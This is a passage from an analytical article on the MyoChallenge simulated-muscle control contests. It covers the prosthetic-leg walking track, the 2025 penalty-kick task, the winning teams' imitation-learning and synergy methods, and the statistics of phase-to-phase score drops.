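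There are as many sets as terrain types, which suggests one set for each. A single set would be a poor fit. On stairs, for example, the default late-swing target of 5° would bring the leg down almost straight and barely lift the foot. With the thigh vertical and a shin of 0.4 metres, bending the knee by 60° raises the ankle by 20 centimetres, roughly the height of a stair. A set for stairs could keep the knee bent until the foot lands on the next step.

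Climbing onto that step is harder. With the knee bent 60°, the default early-stance spring straightens it with 95 newton-metres, while the weight of the 75 kg person from the earlier example bends it with about 147. The team would have to raise the stiffness, rely more on the hip, or always lead with the natural leg. People with above-knee prostheses commonly climb this last way, bringing the prosthesis up beside the natural leg on each stair.

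A policy could switch sets to respond to a stumble as well as to match the terrain. In the stumble described above, switching to a second set with a knee target near 5° in early swing would make the leg resist bending at the next time step, without waiting for the state machine to complete its loop. The policy would have to recognise from the socket force that the leg was carrying weight at the wrong moment. The rules allowed this, but it is unclear from the organisers' summaries whether any team tried it.

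### The 100-metre track

MyoSuite supplied two 100-metre practice courses. The first was flat and intended for beginners. The second had 20 flat metres followed by 80 metres of increasingly difficult ground, and the scoring course resembled it. MyoSuite mentioned added obstacles as one possible variation. The organisers' contest page describes the course as an oval loop, but the documentation mentions no bends.

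At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, 100 metres takes about 71 seconds, more than three times as long as a full chase in the 2023 task. With 0.7-metre steps, the distance takes 143 steps, about half of them on the prosthesis. If each step carried a 1% chance of a fall, the model would finish only 24% of attempts and cover 53 metres on average. To finish half of its attempts, it would need to reduce that risk to about 0.5% per step. The real course was harder than this estimate assumes because its difficulty rose with distance.

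To be ranked, a controller had to walk at least 20 metres, the length of the flat stretch, without falling. This excluded entries that could only topple or lunge forward.

### Ranking by distance

MyoSuite's documentation gives four criteria in strict order, each of which counts only if the earlier ones are tied:

1. The average distance travelled came first, and the longest distance won.
2. The average time to complete the course came second, and the shortest time won.
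3. "Pain" came third. The organisers measured it as the average torque from overextension across the model's rotating joints, and the lowest value won.
4. Total muscle activation came last, as an estimate of metabolic power, and again the lowest value won.

A joint produces overextension torque when something pushes it past the end of its normal range, as when a person leans on a locked knee. The pain criterion discourages walking by resting the body's weight on the joints' end stops, which requires no muscle effort but would hurt a real person.

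The slides by Wang and colleagues list only two criteria, distance first and overall muscular effort second. The two descriptions conflict on which criterion comes second, and neither shows which order the scoring software used.

The conflict between the documentation and the slides probably didn't affect who won. An average distance over several episodes can take so many values that two teams that sometimes fell would almost never tie. The realistic way to tie was for both teams to finish the course in every episode and average exactly 100 metres. In that case, the faster team would win under the documentation, while the team that used its muscles less would win under the slides. Pain would count in the documented order only if the teams' average times were also equal.

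This ranking put distance ahead of speed and efficiency. A fast gait had no advantage over a slow, careful one until both could complete the course, provided the episode lasted long enough. Stiff joints and wasteful muscle use did not put a gait behind a relaxed one that fell a metre earlier. The average also did not distinguish consistent controllers from erratic ones. A controller that always fell at 60 metres would tie with one that finished half its attempts and fell at 20 metres in the rest, even though the second had shown that it could cross every kind of terrain.

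### Results and the "factor of 10"

The contest drew 54 teams and 292 submissions across its arm and leg tracks. MSKBioDyn won the leg track, a year after it came second in chase tag. The physiology award went to a team from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and the student award to LNSGroup from Tsinghua University.

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that the methods developed for the contest surpassed the organisers' baseline by a factor of 10. The abstract does not specify the measure, and the sentence covers both tracks, so the factor may refer to distance on the leg track, success rate on the arm track or some combination.

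If the tenfold improvement does refer to distance, it mainly shows how weak the baseline was. No entry could average more than 100 metres on a 100-metre track, so a baseline ten times worse averaged at most 10 metres. On average, it would have fallen no more than halfway along the flat stretch, short of the 20-metre minimum. A winner could have beaten it tenfold without completing the course. By the estimate used above for the whole track, a 10% risk of falling at each step gives an average of about 6 metres, and a 1% risk gives about 53. A large gain over a weak baseline could therefore come mostly from learning to walk steadily, with no special skill on stairs or rough ground.

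### MSKBioDyn and recordings of human walking

MSKBioDyn used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded movements. Wang and colleagues describe its data as full-body recordings of 120 people walking on flat ground, stairs and slopes in various styles.

The organisers say such data help with search and credit assignment. A policy with 54 muscles can choose from an enormous number of commands at each moment, and almost all of them lead to a fall. A recording provides one sequence of postures that works. Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a result. If the controller acts 100 times a second, a fall after ten seconds follows 54,000 separate muscle commands, and a reward for distance alone gives little indication of which were wrong.

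Imitation replaces that late signal with one at every time step. A common form of reward compares the model's posture with the recorded one:

reward = exp(−k × error²)

Here k sets how strict the comparison is. With k = 10, the reward is 0.90 when a joint angle is off by 0.1 radians (about 6°) and 0.08 when it is off by 0.5 radians. The policy therefore gets feedback as soon as the knee is in the wrong place, long before the error causes a fall. MSKBioDyn may have used a different formula, but any reward of this kind gives feedback this early.

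The organisers also credit the recordings with removing the need for reward engineering, the laborious design of a reward by hand. A hand-written reward for walking needs terms for qualities such as speed, balance and effort, and a small error in their weights can favour an odd gait. A recording of a person specifies all these qualities together. The 2018 contest barely penalised crab walks, but they would score badly against a recording.

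Recordings of movement contain positions and angles but no muscle activations, so the policy must still find commands that produce each posture. The prosthesis adds a difficulty that earlier imitation work with MyoLeg did not have. Recordings of people with two natural legs include a knee and an ankle on both sides, and the policy cannot move those joints on the amputated side. It can copy the thigh on that side, but the prosthetic knee's motion depends on its own springs and thresholds. If the knee bends later than the recorded one, copying the thigh's swing exactly can drive the toes into the ground.

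One solution to this is to adjust the state machine until the prosthesis moves roughly like the recorded leg. Another is to reward imitation only for the biological parts and let the policy learn a gait that suits the device. The second may well be the better model of the real task, since people with an above-knee prosthesis usually walk asymmetrically, and a perfectly symmetrical gait is not obviously the safest for them. It is unclear from the organisers' short description of the entry which approach MSKBioDyn took.

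The organisers say the resulting gait carried over to terrains and tasks outside the data. The recordings cover three of the four terrain types fairly directly, if slopes count as hills. They don't include rough ground, so success there would support the claim. Stairs in the simulator could also differ in height and depth from the recorded ones.

MSKBioDyn's win is good evidence that imitation works on this body, but weaker evidence that imitation caused the team's lead, because the team was already strong in 2023 and a competition does not control for differences in experience, computing power or prosthesis settings. Training the same policy with and without the recordings and comparing the distances walked would test this directly. The comparison would be especially useful on the rough sections, where the policy had no matching example to copy.

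### LNSGroup and muscle synergies

Another way to handle the large number of muscles is to control them in groups. Biomechanists call such a group a muscle synergy, and one long-standing hypothesis is that the nervous system uses synergies to simplify movement. For example, the winners of the 2024 arm track, a team from University College London, used one variable for the muscles that change the distance between thumb and index finger, and another for those that bring the fingers towards the palm.

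*DynSyn* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), a synergy method, also comes from LNSGroup's university. Its algorithm groups muscles by the body's dynamical structure, meaning the way its parts move and act on one another. Muscles that shorten and lengthen together as the body moves are natural candidates for one group. The policy can then learn with far fewer signals and adjust the contribution of individual muscles to the situation.

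The benefit is clearest in exploration. In the earlier example of a knee with 20 small muscles on each side, a single shared command per side makes its 20 muscles act as one, and the standard deviation of the net pull rises back from 0.09 to 0.41. Like DEP-RL and Lattice, DynSyn is meant to improve exploration, but it builds the grouping into the actions.

If two grouped muscles always receive the same command, the policy can never use one without the other, even when a movement requires it. Adjusting muscles individually matters for this reason. A wider range of adjustment lets the body do more but makes learning harder, which is the problem grouping was meant to solve.

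The 2024 body is a particular challenge for any such method because muscle groups that suit a whole leg do not suit the amputated one, where muscles that once moved the knee are gone or act only at the hip. A method that finds groups from the body's own dynamics can do so separately for each leg, whereas groups copied from anatomy textbooks or recordings of healthy walkers would need correction by hand. He and colleagues report that DynSyn could control very large muscle models on which other algorithms failed, which suggests that it could handle 54 muscles.

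LNSGroup probably used DynSyn in the contest, but this is unconfirmed. Three of DynSyn's four developers, Chenhui Zuo, Chengtian Ma and Yanan Sui, also co-wrote the 2024 competition paper, which lists muscle synergy among the successful techniques. However, LNSGroup's student award does not show that the team competed on the leg track, because MyoSuite reserved the award for university or school teams but did not tie it to either task. The organisers also present synergies mainly as a lesson from the arm track. LNSGroup's result therefore cannot show how well synergies work for walking with a prosthesis.

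### The UCSD team and the physiology award

The physiology award belonged to the leg track. MyoSuite describes it as a prize for the best-scoring team that could solve the running task with the highest physiological metric. That description doesn't define the metric, but the ranking criteria in MyoSuite's documentation label pain as the physiological one. The prize probably went to an entry that travelled far while putting little force on its joints' end stops. If so, it rewarded a quality that almost never came into play in the main ranking.

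The UCSD entry, which the poster lists as LocoUSCD, may also have walked in a more human way than some entries that went further, but its low overextension torque is only partial evidence for that. A model could keep its joints well inside their range by walking in a deep crouch, which would tire a real person quickly. Measuring muscle activation would reveal the crouch, because holding the body up on bent knees takes constant effort. A metric that combined torque and activation would be harder to satisfy with an odd gait than either measure alone.

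The team's method is less clear than MSKBioDyn's. The competition paper lists model-based reinforcement learning as an important technique, along with imitation and synergies. Nicklas Hansen, a co-author of the paper, developed such methods at UCSD, so the team may well have used one.

In model-based learning, the system learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to compare several courses of action before choosing one. On uneven ground, it could use the height map to compare places to put the natural foot. Prediction is harder because the prosthesis is hidden from the system. Two moments can look the same in the observations while the prosthetic knee is at different angles, so the same muscle commands may lead to a firm landing in one case and a fall in the other. A predictor that also uses the last few observations is more likely to distinguish them.

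## How was the 2025 penalty-kick task run, and why did only one team score?

In the 2025 leg task, a simulated player had to walk up to a ball and kick it into a goal. In most of the deciding trials, it had to get the ball past a moving goalkeeper. The player had no arms. It had 290 muscles, and 210 of them were in a torso that could bend, so a policy had to hold the spine up as well as balance on two feet.

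Servette MyoClub, from the Swiss university EPFL, was the only team to score. It scored in 100% of its Phase 1 trials and 32% of its Phase 2 trials. The only other team in the soccer ranking, Ligament Legends, had 0% in Phase 1 and so missed the 10% needed to advance. Wang and colleagues also mention scores of 41% for KAIST_RISE and 18% for MusclePower without naming the track. Neither team is in the soccer ranking, so both scores must come from table tennis.

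### The rules and the three sets of conditions

A trial succeeded if the whole ball was inside the net before time ran out. The goal was 7.32 metres wide, like a real one, and 2.50 metres high, 6 centimetres more than a real one. The ball weighed 450 grams and started from the same place every time, with the player behind it and facing the goal. The other conditions changed between phases, as Wang and colleagues list them:

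| Setting | Phase 1 | Phase 2, as published | Hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's start along the pitch (m) | 39.0 | 38.0 to 39.0 | 36.5 to 39.0 |
| Player's start to the side (m) | 0 | −1.0 to 1.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Joint noise | 0 | up to ±0.02 | up to ±0.03 |
| Time limit (s) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Stationary keeper | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Randomly moving keeper | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Ball-tracking keeper | 0% | 10% | 45% |
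| Keeper's speed (m/s) | none | 1 to 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |

In the hidden evaluation, the player could start up to 2.5 metres further back than in Phase 1 and up to 2.5 metres to either side. This adds at most about 3.5 metres to the walk, or 2.5 seconds at an ordinary walking pace, but it changes the angle of the player's approach to the ball.

Joint noise is a random amount added to each joint angle at the start. If the unit is radians, as is usual in MuJoCo, 0.03 is 1.7°. Because the hip, knee and ankle lie one above another, the trunk starts about 5° off if all three have errors of this size that lean the same way.

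MyoSuite's rules for the teams describe larger starting areas than the organisers' paper does. Under the rules, the player could start anywhere in an area of 1 by 2 metres in Phase 1 and 2 by 4 metres in Phase 2. The two accounts differ most on Phase 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as having no variation. By either account, the hidden area of 2.5 by 5 metres was larger than any area the teams knew about.

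The goalkeeper was a simple figure built from MuJoCo's basic shapes, and it never left the goal line. For each trial, the environment set the keeper to stand still at a random point on the line, move randomly along it, or track the ball.

A slow shot can beat a randomly moving keeper that happens to be elsewhere, but a keeper that tracks the ball is much harder to beat this way. The tracking keeper has time to line up with the ball while the player walks. If the ball lies 11 metres from the middle of the goal, as in a real penalty, a low shot towards a post moves 3.66 metres sideways over 11 metres forward. To outrun a keeper that moves at 3.5 metres per second, the ball needs a forward speed of more than 10.5 metres per second, and for a keeper at 5.5 it needs more than 16.5. The keeper's width raises both figures.

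Teams were ranked by the share of trials that ended in a goal, but in Phase 2, teams within 10% of each other were ranked by effort, with the lower effort ahead. Table tennis had the same rule, and BioSyn took second place there with 60%, ahead of LNSGroup with 61%, because it used far less effort. Effort did not affect the soccer ranking because only one team reached Phase 2.

According to the organisers' contest page, MyoChallenge (2025), each team could make up to five submissions a day in the opening phase, and the soccer award would go to the team with the most goals in Phase 2. Wang and colleagues report that the whole competition ran from 21 July to 8 November.

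### Learning from scratch

Wang and colleagues report that Servette MyoClub tried the obvious approach for comparison, training a policy on the whole task from the start with the same reward that later worked for the team. It failed entirely because the policy could not learn to balance, walk and kick at the same time.

The task is hard to learn partly because a reward for the ball's speed, like a reward for goals, stays at zero until a foot touches the ball. Early in training, the simulated body falls before that happens, so every attempt earns the same reward and the algorithm can't learn which falls came closer to a kick.

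The number of muscles cannot alone explain why only one team scored. The table-tennis model had 273, nearly as many as the soccer player, and more than 12 teams beat the organisers' baseline in Phase 1 of that track. But two actuators moved the table-tennis model's pelvis, so its policy never had to balance on two feet. Table-tennis teams could also start from a baseline controller that returned about 3% of balls.

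Soccer teams had no such baseline. The organisers pointed them to existing walking controllers for MyoLeg, including DEP-RL, but those were made for the legs alone. A team that used one still had to find commands for the 210 torso muscles, and any torso movement would disturb the balance the controller had learned.

Every team had access to recordings of human movement. The organisers recommended public collections such as AMASS, a large motion-capture archive, and offered a bot that converted uploaded videos into skeleton movements. Teams still had to turn this data into a policy that could keep a 290-muscle body upright. Servette MyoClub took about 14 days to get from imitation to a first kicking policy, using one high-end GPU and 128 CPU threads. At that pace, a team that chose a poor reward could repeat the work only a few times before the contest closed.

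The winners also had a head start because their team included Merkourios Simos and Alexander Mathis, two of the three people who developed KINESIS, a walking policy for muscle-driven bodies. They first published it in March 2025, four months before the contest opened.

### KINESIS, the walking policy

KINESIS, like MSKBioDyn's 2024 entry, learned by imitation. Its developers selected 1,054 clips, totalling 1.8 hours, from a public collection. The clips show people walking forwards at various speeds, turning gradually, making U-turns, walking backwards and running, but not kicking.

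*KINESIS* describes three versions of the body. The simplest is MyoLeg, which has a rigid trunk. The second adds six abdominal muscles, and the third adds a fully muscled back, for a total of 290 muscles. The third has the same legs and number of muscles as the 2025 soccer player, so it was a natural starting point.

At each time step, the policy observed the state of the body and the pose that the recorded person would have one step later. Its reward compared eight points on the body (the head, the pelvis, and both knees, ankles and toes) with the recording. In the form that Servette MyoClub used, matching the points' positions had a weight of 0.6 and matching their speeds a weight of 0.2. An upright pelvis and low muscle use had weights of 0.1 each. The position part was:

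position reward = exp(−200 × sum of squared distances in metres)

If one point is 5 centimetres off and the rest are exact, the formula gives exp(−0.5), or 0.61. At 10 centimetres it gives 0.14, and at 15 centimetres 0.01. An error of more than 15 centimetres in any single point ended the episode. The policy therefore spent its practice time close to human postures and had little chance to collect reward while falling or crouching.

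Each episode began at a random moment in a random clip, with the body already in the recorded pose. This removed another obstacle to learning from scratch, because the policy could train on the middle of a stride before it could get there by itself.

Some clips were harder than others, and learning one movement could interfere with learning another. The developers first trained a network on all the clips until its success rate stopped rising. They then trained a copy of it only on the clips where the original had failed, and repeated this until no failed clips remained. This took three networks, called experts. A smaller network chose between them at each step.

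The 290-muscle version succeeded 96.9% of the time on 108 clips it had not trained on, compared with 94.1% for an 80-muscle version that set activations the same way. The extra muscles therefore did no harm once the policy had a recorded movement to follow. Training combined PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy in small steps using only its latest attempts, with the Lattice exploration method described among the 2023 entries. A standard algorithm could therefore control this body when given a dense reward and a good starting pose.

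### From walking to a target

Servette MyoClub kept only the first of the three experts, which had trained the longest and was best at walking forwards. The team then had to make this expert go somewhere without a recording to follow.

The team did this by changing the observation, in which KINESIS takes as input a target position for every tracked point on the body. They set the pelvis's target to the place where the player should go and every other target to that point's current position, so that only the pelvis was away from its target. A policy that had learned to reduce such differences by walking would therefore tend to step forwards. According to Wang and colleagues, the original KINESIS policy moved towards the ball and touched it before any further training.

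The team replaced the rewards for matching a recording with a reward for progress:

reward = previous distance to the target − current distance

Progress rewards measured how much closer the player got to the target, so detours and pacing back and forth earned nothing extra. For example, a player that starts 1.2 metres away, walks to 0.5 metres, drifts back to 0.8 and stops at 0.05 gets progress rewards of 0.7, −0.3 and 0.75. These add up to 1.15, the overall distance gained in metres. There was also a bonus of 1 whenever the pelvis was within 10 centimetres of the target.

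Targets came from a 2-by-2-metre square around the player, so none was more than about 1.4 metres away. Training continued until the policy could reach any point in the square.

### The kick reward

The team next moved the policy to the penalty task, with the ball's position as the target, and trained it with a new reward. If the ball's forward speed is at least 0.01 metres per second and at least as high as its sideways speed, the reward equals the forward speed. Otherwise it is zero. (The exact formula adds a tiny constant to the sideways speed to avoid division by zero.)

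A ball that moves forward at 2 metres per second and sideways at 1 has a ratio of 2 and earns 2, while one that moves forward at 1 and sideways at 2 has a ratio of 0.5 and earns 0. The condition therefore limits rewards to kicks within 45° of straight ahead. Within that range, direction doesn't change the reward for a given forward speed, so a ball moving forward at 5 metres per second and sideways at 4 earns as much as one moving straight ahead at 5.

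The cone is much wider than the goal. From a central spot 11 metres out, each post is only about 18° from straight ahead. The ball with a forward speed of 2 and a sideways speed of 1 would drift 5.5 metres sideways by the time it reached the goal line and miss the post by 1.8 metres, but it would still earn its full reward on the way. The formula helps the policy learn to strike the ball hard and roughly forwards, but it does not teach it to aim.

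If the policy collected this reward at every time step, the total also depended on how long the ball kept rolling. Apart from any discount for later rewards, a ball rolling at 2 metres per second for five seconds would earn as much as one at 10 metres per second for one second, because both travel 10 metres. A harder kick would still earn more reward if it made the ball go further. The organisers judged the simulated kicks to be slower and less precise than an elite player's.

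The result was the teacher, a policy that could reliably walk to the ball and kick it. It had trained with no joint noise and only small changes in starting position. In the challenge's evaluation setting it scored about 25% of the time.

### Copying the teacher into a student

The teacher could not enter the contest as it was. It read the 453 numbers of a KINESIS observation, and the MyoChallenge environment supplied different ones. The team therefore trained a second policy, the student, to give the teacher's muscle commands from the contest's observations. It did so in three stages:

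1. The teacher played in the MyoChallenge environment with random starting positions and joint noise. The team kept only the episodes with successful kicks and recorded both kinds of observation along with the teacher's commands.
2. The student learned to predict those commands from the contest's observations.
3. The student then controlled the body itself. At every step, the teacher received the matching KINESIS observation and calculated what it would have done, and the student adjusted its commands towards the teacher's.

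The third stage puts the student in control during training to address a common weakness of imitation. A student that trains only on recordings of good kicks never learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it leans slightly too far forward, it enters a posture the teacher never reached, makes a worse choice there and soon falls. A student in control during training reaches such postures and learns the teacher's response to them.

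After this stage, the student's muscle activations still typically differed from the teacher's by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a mean squared difference of about 0.019). Even so, the student scored 34% of the time, nine percentage points more than its teacher.

The team suggests that the student benefited from the different observations and from practising with noise. Selecting successful kicks in the first stage may also have helped. The paper does not separate these causes or report how many trials each of the two rates is based on. The difference between the rates would be only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 trials each, but more than four with 1,000 each, which chance could hardly explain.

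### Final reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the student practised the task itself with PPO. To keep a few bad updates from destroying its ability to walk, the team considered a tighter limit on how much each update could change the policy, a lower learning rate, and an extra penalty for departing from the behaviour it had copied. Episodes ended early if the player lost its balance or the ball was clearly out of scoring range.

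After 100,000 steps of this training, the goal rate was still about 34%, but the policy used much less energy. The policy had therefore learned nearly all of its scoring ability in the earlier stages.

The official Phase 2 score of 32% is within two percentage points of the team's own figure, a gap smaller than the standard error of almost five points for such a score over 100 trials. Neither figure fits well with the team's statement that the final policy "consistently converted" penalties against all three types of keeper, because a policy that scores about a third of the time may sometimes beat each type but misses more often than it scores.

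### How many muscle signals does the kick need?

Servette MyoClub also used its policy to test an idea from neuroscience. In recordings from people and animals, a few combined patterns often account for most muscle activity. One explanation is that the brain simplifies its task by controlling muscles in groups, which is the idea behind the synergy methods of 2024. Another is that the patterns merely result from skilled movement, and that good control still needs many separate signals.

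The team recorded the muscle signals from 1,000 penalty-kick episodes and split them into principal components. Each component is a fixed pattern across all the muscles, and the components are ordered by how much variation they explain. The first 50 explained 95.03% of the variance, which would usually suggest that the policy controls its 290 muscles with about 50 signals.

The team then tested this directly by sending the muscles only the part of the policy's command that a chosen set of components could reproduce at each time step. The player needed at least 120 components to reach 95% of its normal performance, which means a goal rate of about 32% instead of 34%.

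Components 51 to 120 thus add very little variance but matter for the result, probably because some essential commands are small or rare. For example, a brief correction at the ankle barely changes total muscle activity, but without it the player may fall before reaching the ball.

This is a reason not to judge a synergy method by how well it reconstructs muscle signals. A policy limited to 50 signals from the start might still work, because it could learn to walk differently. The test instead cut signals from a policy that had learned to rely on all of them. ActingAI won the table-tennis track with a policy that chose only 32 joint targets, which a separate controller converted into commands for 273 muscles.

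### Did the policy know where the goalkeeper was?

Servette MyoClub says its goal rate may have stopped at 34% because the observations did not include the goalkeeper's state. But in the same paper, Wang and colleagues list the keeper's position among the observations, as two of the 418 numbers.

The rules MyoSuite published for the teams support Servette MyoClub. The list in those rules has the same entries as the paper's except for the keeper, and adds up to 416. The team's own list also includes the length, speed and force of each muscle and the force from the ground, none of which appears in the other two lists. With one value of each kind per muscle, the muscle entries alone would come to 870 numbers. The three lists therefore cannot all describe what the winning policy received.

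The simplest explanation is that the software could provide the keeper's position but did not include it by default, or that the organisers added it later. In either case, the team's account would be correct for its own entry. The perfect Phase 1 score doesn't settle whether the policy could locate the keeper. If the keeper stood at a new random place in each trial and blocked just 5% of shots, a policy that could not locate it would have only a 0.6% chance of scoring 100 times in a row. But if Phase 1 really had no variation, the keeper always stood in the same place and the policy needed to find only one shot that worked.

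The missing information matters most when the keeper moves. A policy without it can learn which shot works best on average, but cannot choose the side that is open. The team reports that the policy learned angled kicks towards the corners without a specific reward for them, and attributes this to the keepers' random movement, the off-centre starts and a reward for goals. The published kick formula has no term for goals, so that reward was presumably used in the final stage.

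### An effort above the maximum

The winner's Phase 2 effort of 1.3174 is above 1, the highest value the effort formula allows. The Phase 1 effort of 0.9265 is within the limit but also doubtful. The formula squares activations between 0 and 1, which never makes them larger, so the average activation would have to be at least 0.9265. Almost every muscle would have to pull at nearly full strength, which would lock the joints and leave the player hardly able to walk to the ball.

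Both figures would make sense if the organisers squared the policy's raw outputs before the software limited them to the permitted range. A neural network can produce values well outside −1 to 1, and a typical output of only about 1.15 would give an effort of 1.3174. A scaling error is also possible, but Wang and colleagues say that they recalculated all efforts with the stated formula, which makes a simple mix-up between old and new units less likely.

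The error could not have changed the soccer ranking, but because of it, the effort figures don't measure how hard the simulated muscles worked and can't confirm that the final training stage saved energy. The figures were higher in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, though the conditions were harder and the team may have submitted different policies.

### No leg task in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 competitions for its 2026 conference, and the MyoChallenge is not among them. There was therefore no new leg task there to compare with the penalty kick.

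The soccer task is a permanent environment in version 3 of MyoSuite, along with chase tag and the prosthetic-leg run. For tasks that support it, this version can train policies in thousands of simulations at once on a single graphics processor, which could shorten the two weeks that Servette MyoClub needed. The update also changed some environments and corrected the leg models. Its developers warn that older policies may need retraining, and a new soccer score may not be directly comparable with the 32% of 2025.

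For future editions, Wang and colleagues plan to move to graphics processors and give teams pretrained policies from MuscleMimic, a newer project on full-body imitation. Teams could then start with a body that already walks, as only Servette MyoClub could in 2025, and spend the contest learning to aim and beat the goalkeeper.

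## What do the hidden test conditions measure?

Every leg team with published results in both phases did much worse in Phase 2. The drop could come from overfitting, which MyoChallenge wanted to avoid when it split the 2023 contest into two phases, from the harder tasks that the organisers set in Phase 2, or from both. The published scores don't separate the two effects.

### What the organisers withheld each year

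In each edition, the organisers ran the policies on their server, so teams did not see the individual scoring trials. This alone guards against policies that work only on particular practice trials. How much else the organisers withheld varied from year to year.

In 2023, teams knew they might have to chase or evade. The organisers announced that Phase 2 would focus on generalisation, but their page gives no ranges for it. The only sign that the scoring conditions differed is a separate version of the task called "P2eval", and we can't tell from the name what those conditions were.

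In 2024, teams knew most of the difficulty in advance because they could practise on a course much like the scoring one. The only warning from MyoSuite was that the ranges of variation might change. The hidden part was therefore the exact ground in each trial and possibly how extreme that ground could get.

The 2025 record is the most complete because Wang and colleagues published the hidden values afterwards. Teams knew that Phase 2 would have varied starts, some moving keepers and a time limit of 10 seconds instead of 20. They did not know how much more widely the starts would vary in the scoring trials, or what share of the keepers would move.

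The organisers' paper and MyoSuite's rules for the teams give different areas for the announced Phase 2 starting positions. If the software drew starting positions evenly, 16% of hidden starts fell inside the paper's area and 64% fell inside the larger area in the rules. Either way, many trials began in positions where a team that trained only on the announced ranges had never practised.

However, a condition outside the announced range is not necessarily difficult. The hidden trials raised the limit on joint noise from 0.02 to 0.03. Noise was drawn separately for each of 46 joint angles, so almost every hidden trial had at least one angle with noise beyond the old limit. But if the unit is radians, the noise exceeded that limit by at most 0.6°.

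### Scores in both phases

The table includes every leg team with a published result in both phases. For 2023, it shows the share of episodes won, calculated from the leaderboard points. For 2025, it shows the share of trials that ended in a goal. The last column gives the standard error of the drop between phases, which measures how much the drop would typically vary by chance if the organisers repeated both tests.

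| Year | Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Fall (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GaitNet | 98% | 64% | 34 | 5 |
| 2023 | MSKBioDyn | 61% | 20% | 41 | 8 |
| 2025 | Servette MyoClub | 100% | 32% | 68 | 5 |

There is no row for 2024. According to MyoSuite's published calendar, that edition had an open stage for releasing the models and only one scored stage, so there was no earlier score to compare with the final one.

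All three drops are at least five times their standard errors, so chance cannot explain them. The table probably understates the typical drop, because the 2023 leaderboards list only the top three teams in each phase. Lattice won 49% of its episodes in Phase 1 but was not in the top three in Phase 2. If it took part in Phase 2, it probably won no more than 9%, the share won by third-placed CarbonSiliconAI.

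The perfect score in 2025 may reflect the same kick repeated in every trial. Wang and colleagues describe Phase 1 as having no variation. If the keeper also stood in the same place every time, a policy that always gives the same commands for the same observations would produce the same kick in every trial. It could score only 0% or 100%, and 100 trials would provide no more information than one. The two soccer teams' scores, 100% and 0%, fit this pattern, although a team that never learned to kick would score 0% under any conditions.

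### How much of the fall is difficulty?

The reconstructed scoring formula gives a rough answer for 2023. Phase 1 seems to have consisted only of chases, while Phase 2 had about 50 chases and 49 evasions. GaitNet won 63 episodes in Phase 2. If it still caught the opponent in 49 of 50 chases, as its Phase 1 rate would predict, it won only 14 evasions. The addition of evasion would then account for essentially all of the 34-point drop.

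GaitNet got worse at chasing in Phase 2. Its chases lasted 7.8 seconds on average, up from 3.2 in Phase 1, so it caught the opponent less often, more slowly or both. MSKBioDyn's decline is clearer. It won only 20 episodes in total, so it caught the opponent in at most 20 of 50 chases (40%), down from 61%. The opponent may have become harder to catch, or the policy may have depended on the conditions of Phase 1, but the leaderboard doesn't show which.

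In 2025, the mix of goalkeepers alone could have produced a large fall. Suppose a policy scores 80% of the time against a stationary keeper, 40% against a randomly moving one and 15% against one that tracks the ball. These rates are invented, but the shares of each keeper are the real ones:

- Phase 1, with only stationary keepers: 80%
- Phase 2 as announced: 0.60 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.10 × 15 = 61.5%
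- Hidden evaluation: 0.10 × 80 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.45 × 15 = 32.75%

The policy's performance against each type of keeper does not change, but its score falls by 47 points. The shorter time limit could have a similar effect. A player that needs 12 seconds to walk up and shoot would score under the Phase 1 limit but never under the Phase 2 limit.

In the 2025 table-tennis results of Wang and colleagues, the change from Phase 1 to Phase 2 seems to have hurt some entries more than others. CIAO Group (96%) and Servette MyoClub (94%) came second and third in Phase 1, but BioSyn and LNSGroup took those places in Phase 2 with about 60%. If the change had lowered every team's score equally, the order would have stayed the same. Unless CIAO Group and Servette MyoClub dropped out, their policies probably depended more on the Phase 1 conditions than those of BioSyn and LNSGroup did.

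### A comparison that would separate the two

One could score the same finished policy on fresh trials from the announced Phase 2 settings and then on trials from the hidden ones. Both tests include the announced difficulty, so the difference in score would come from the hidden changes. Changing one setting at a time would then show whether the starting area, the joint noise or the goalkeepers lowered the score most.

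This gap would still include some difficulty, since a keeper that tracks the ball is harder to beat for any policy. A second policy, trained on the hidden ranges, could serve as a reference:

effect of fitting the announced settings ≈ fall of the entry − fall of the reference

For example, suppose an entry falls from 60% to 32% under the hidden settings, while the reference, which was trained on those settings, falls from 55% to 45%. The entry falls 18 points more than the reference, and that difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the entry depended on the announced settings. Using several reference policies would improve the estimate, because any single one might have its own weaknesses.

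Anyone could now make the first comparison for the penalty kick, because Wang and colleagues provide the evaluation environments and their settings in a public repository and Servette MyoClub has published its submission. With goal rates near 32%, a 10-percentage-point gap would be three times its standard error after about 400 trials in each setting. Trials last at most 10 seconds, so each setting would take at most 4,000 seconds of simulated time.

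The team's own figure of 34% could almost serve as such a comparison, but Wang and colleagues do not report the exact settings behind it. If the team measured it on the announced Phase 2 settings, the official 32% would mean that the hidden changes made little difference. If it used the hidden settings, both figures measure performance under the same conditions.

### Sampling error

A score over a limited number of trials is an estimate of how often the policy would succeed in the long run. For a success rate p over n independent trials:

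standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.32 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.002176) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so Servette MyoClub's long-run goal rate under the hidden conditions was probably between 23% and 41%. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, citing the limited sample size, but the standard error of a success rate can be calculated from just the score and the number of trials.

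The difference between two teams' scores is less certain than either score. If both teams score about 32% over 100 trials, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 13 points or more. The 2025 rule of ranking teams by effort when their scores were within 10% of each other was sensible because it kept many gaps that could easily be luck from deciding the order.

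Distances vary even more from one trial to the next. The walker in the earlier example, with a 1% risk of falling at each step, averages 53 metres on the 100-metre track, but the standard deviation of a single attempt is about 35 metres. The standard error of the average would be 3.5 metres over 100 attempts and 11 metres over 10. MyoSuite promised "multiple" episodes without giving a number. If there were only 10, the average distances of two equally skilled walkers could easily have been 15 metres apart.

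### The luck of repeated submissions

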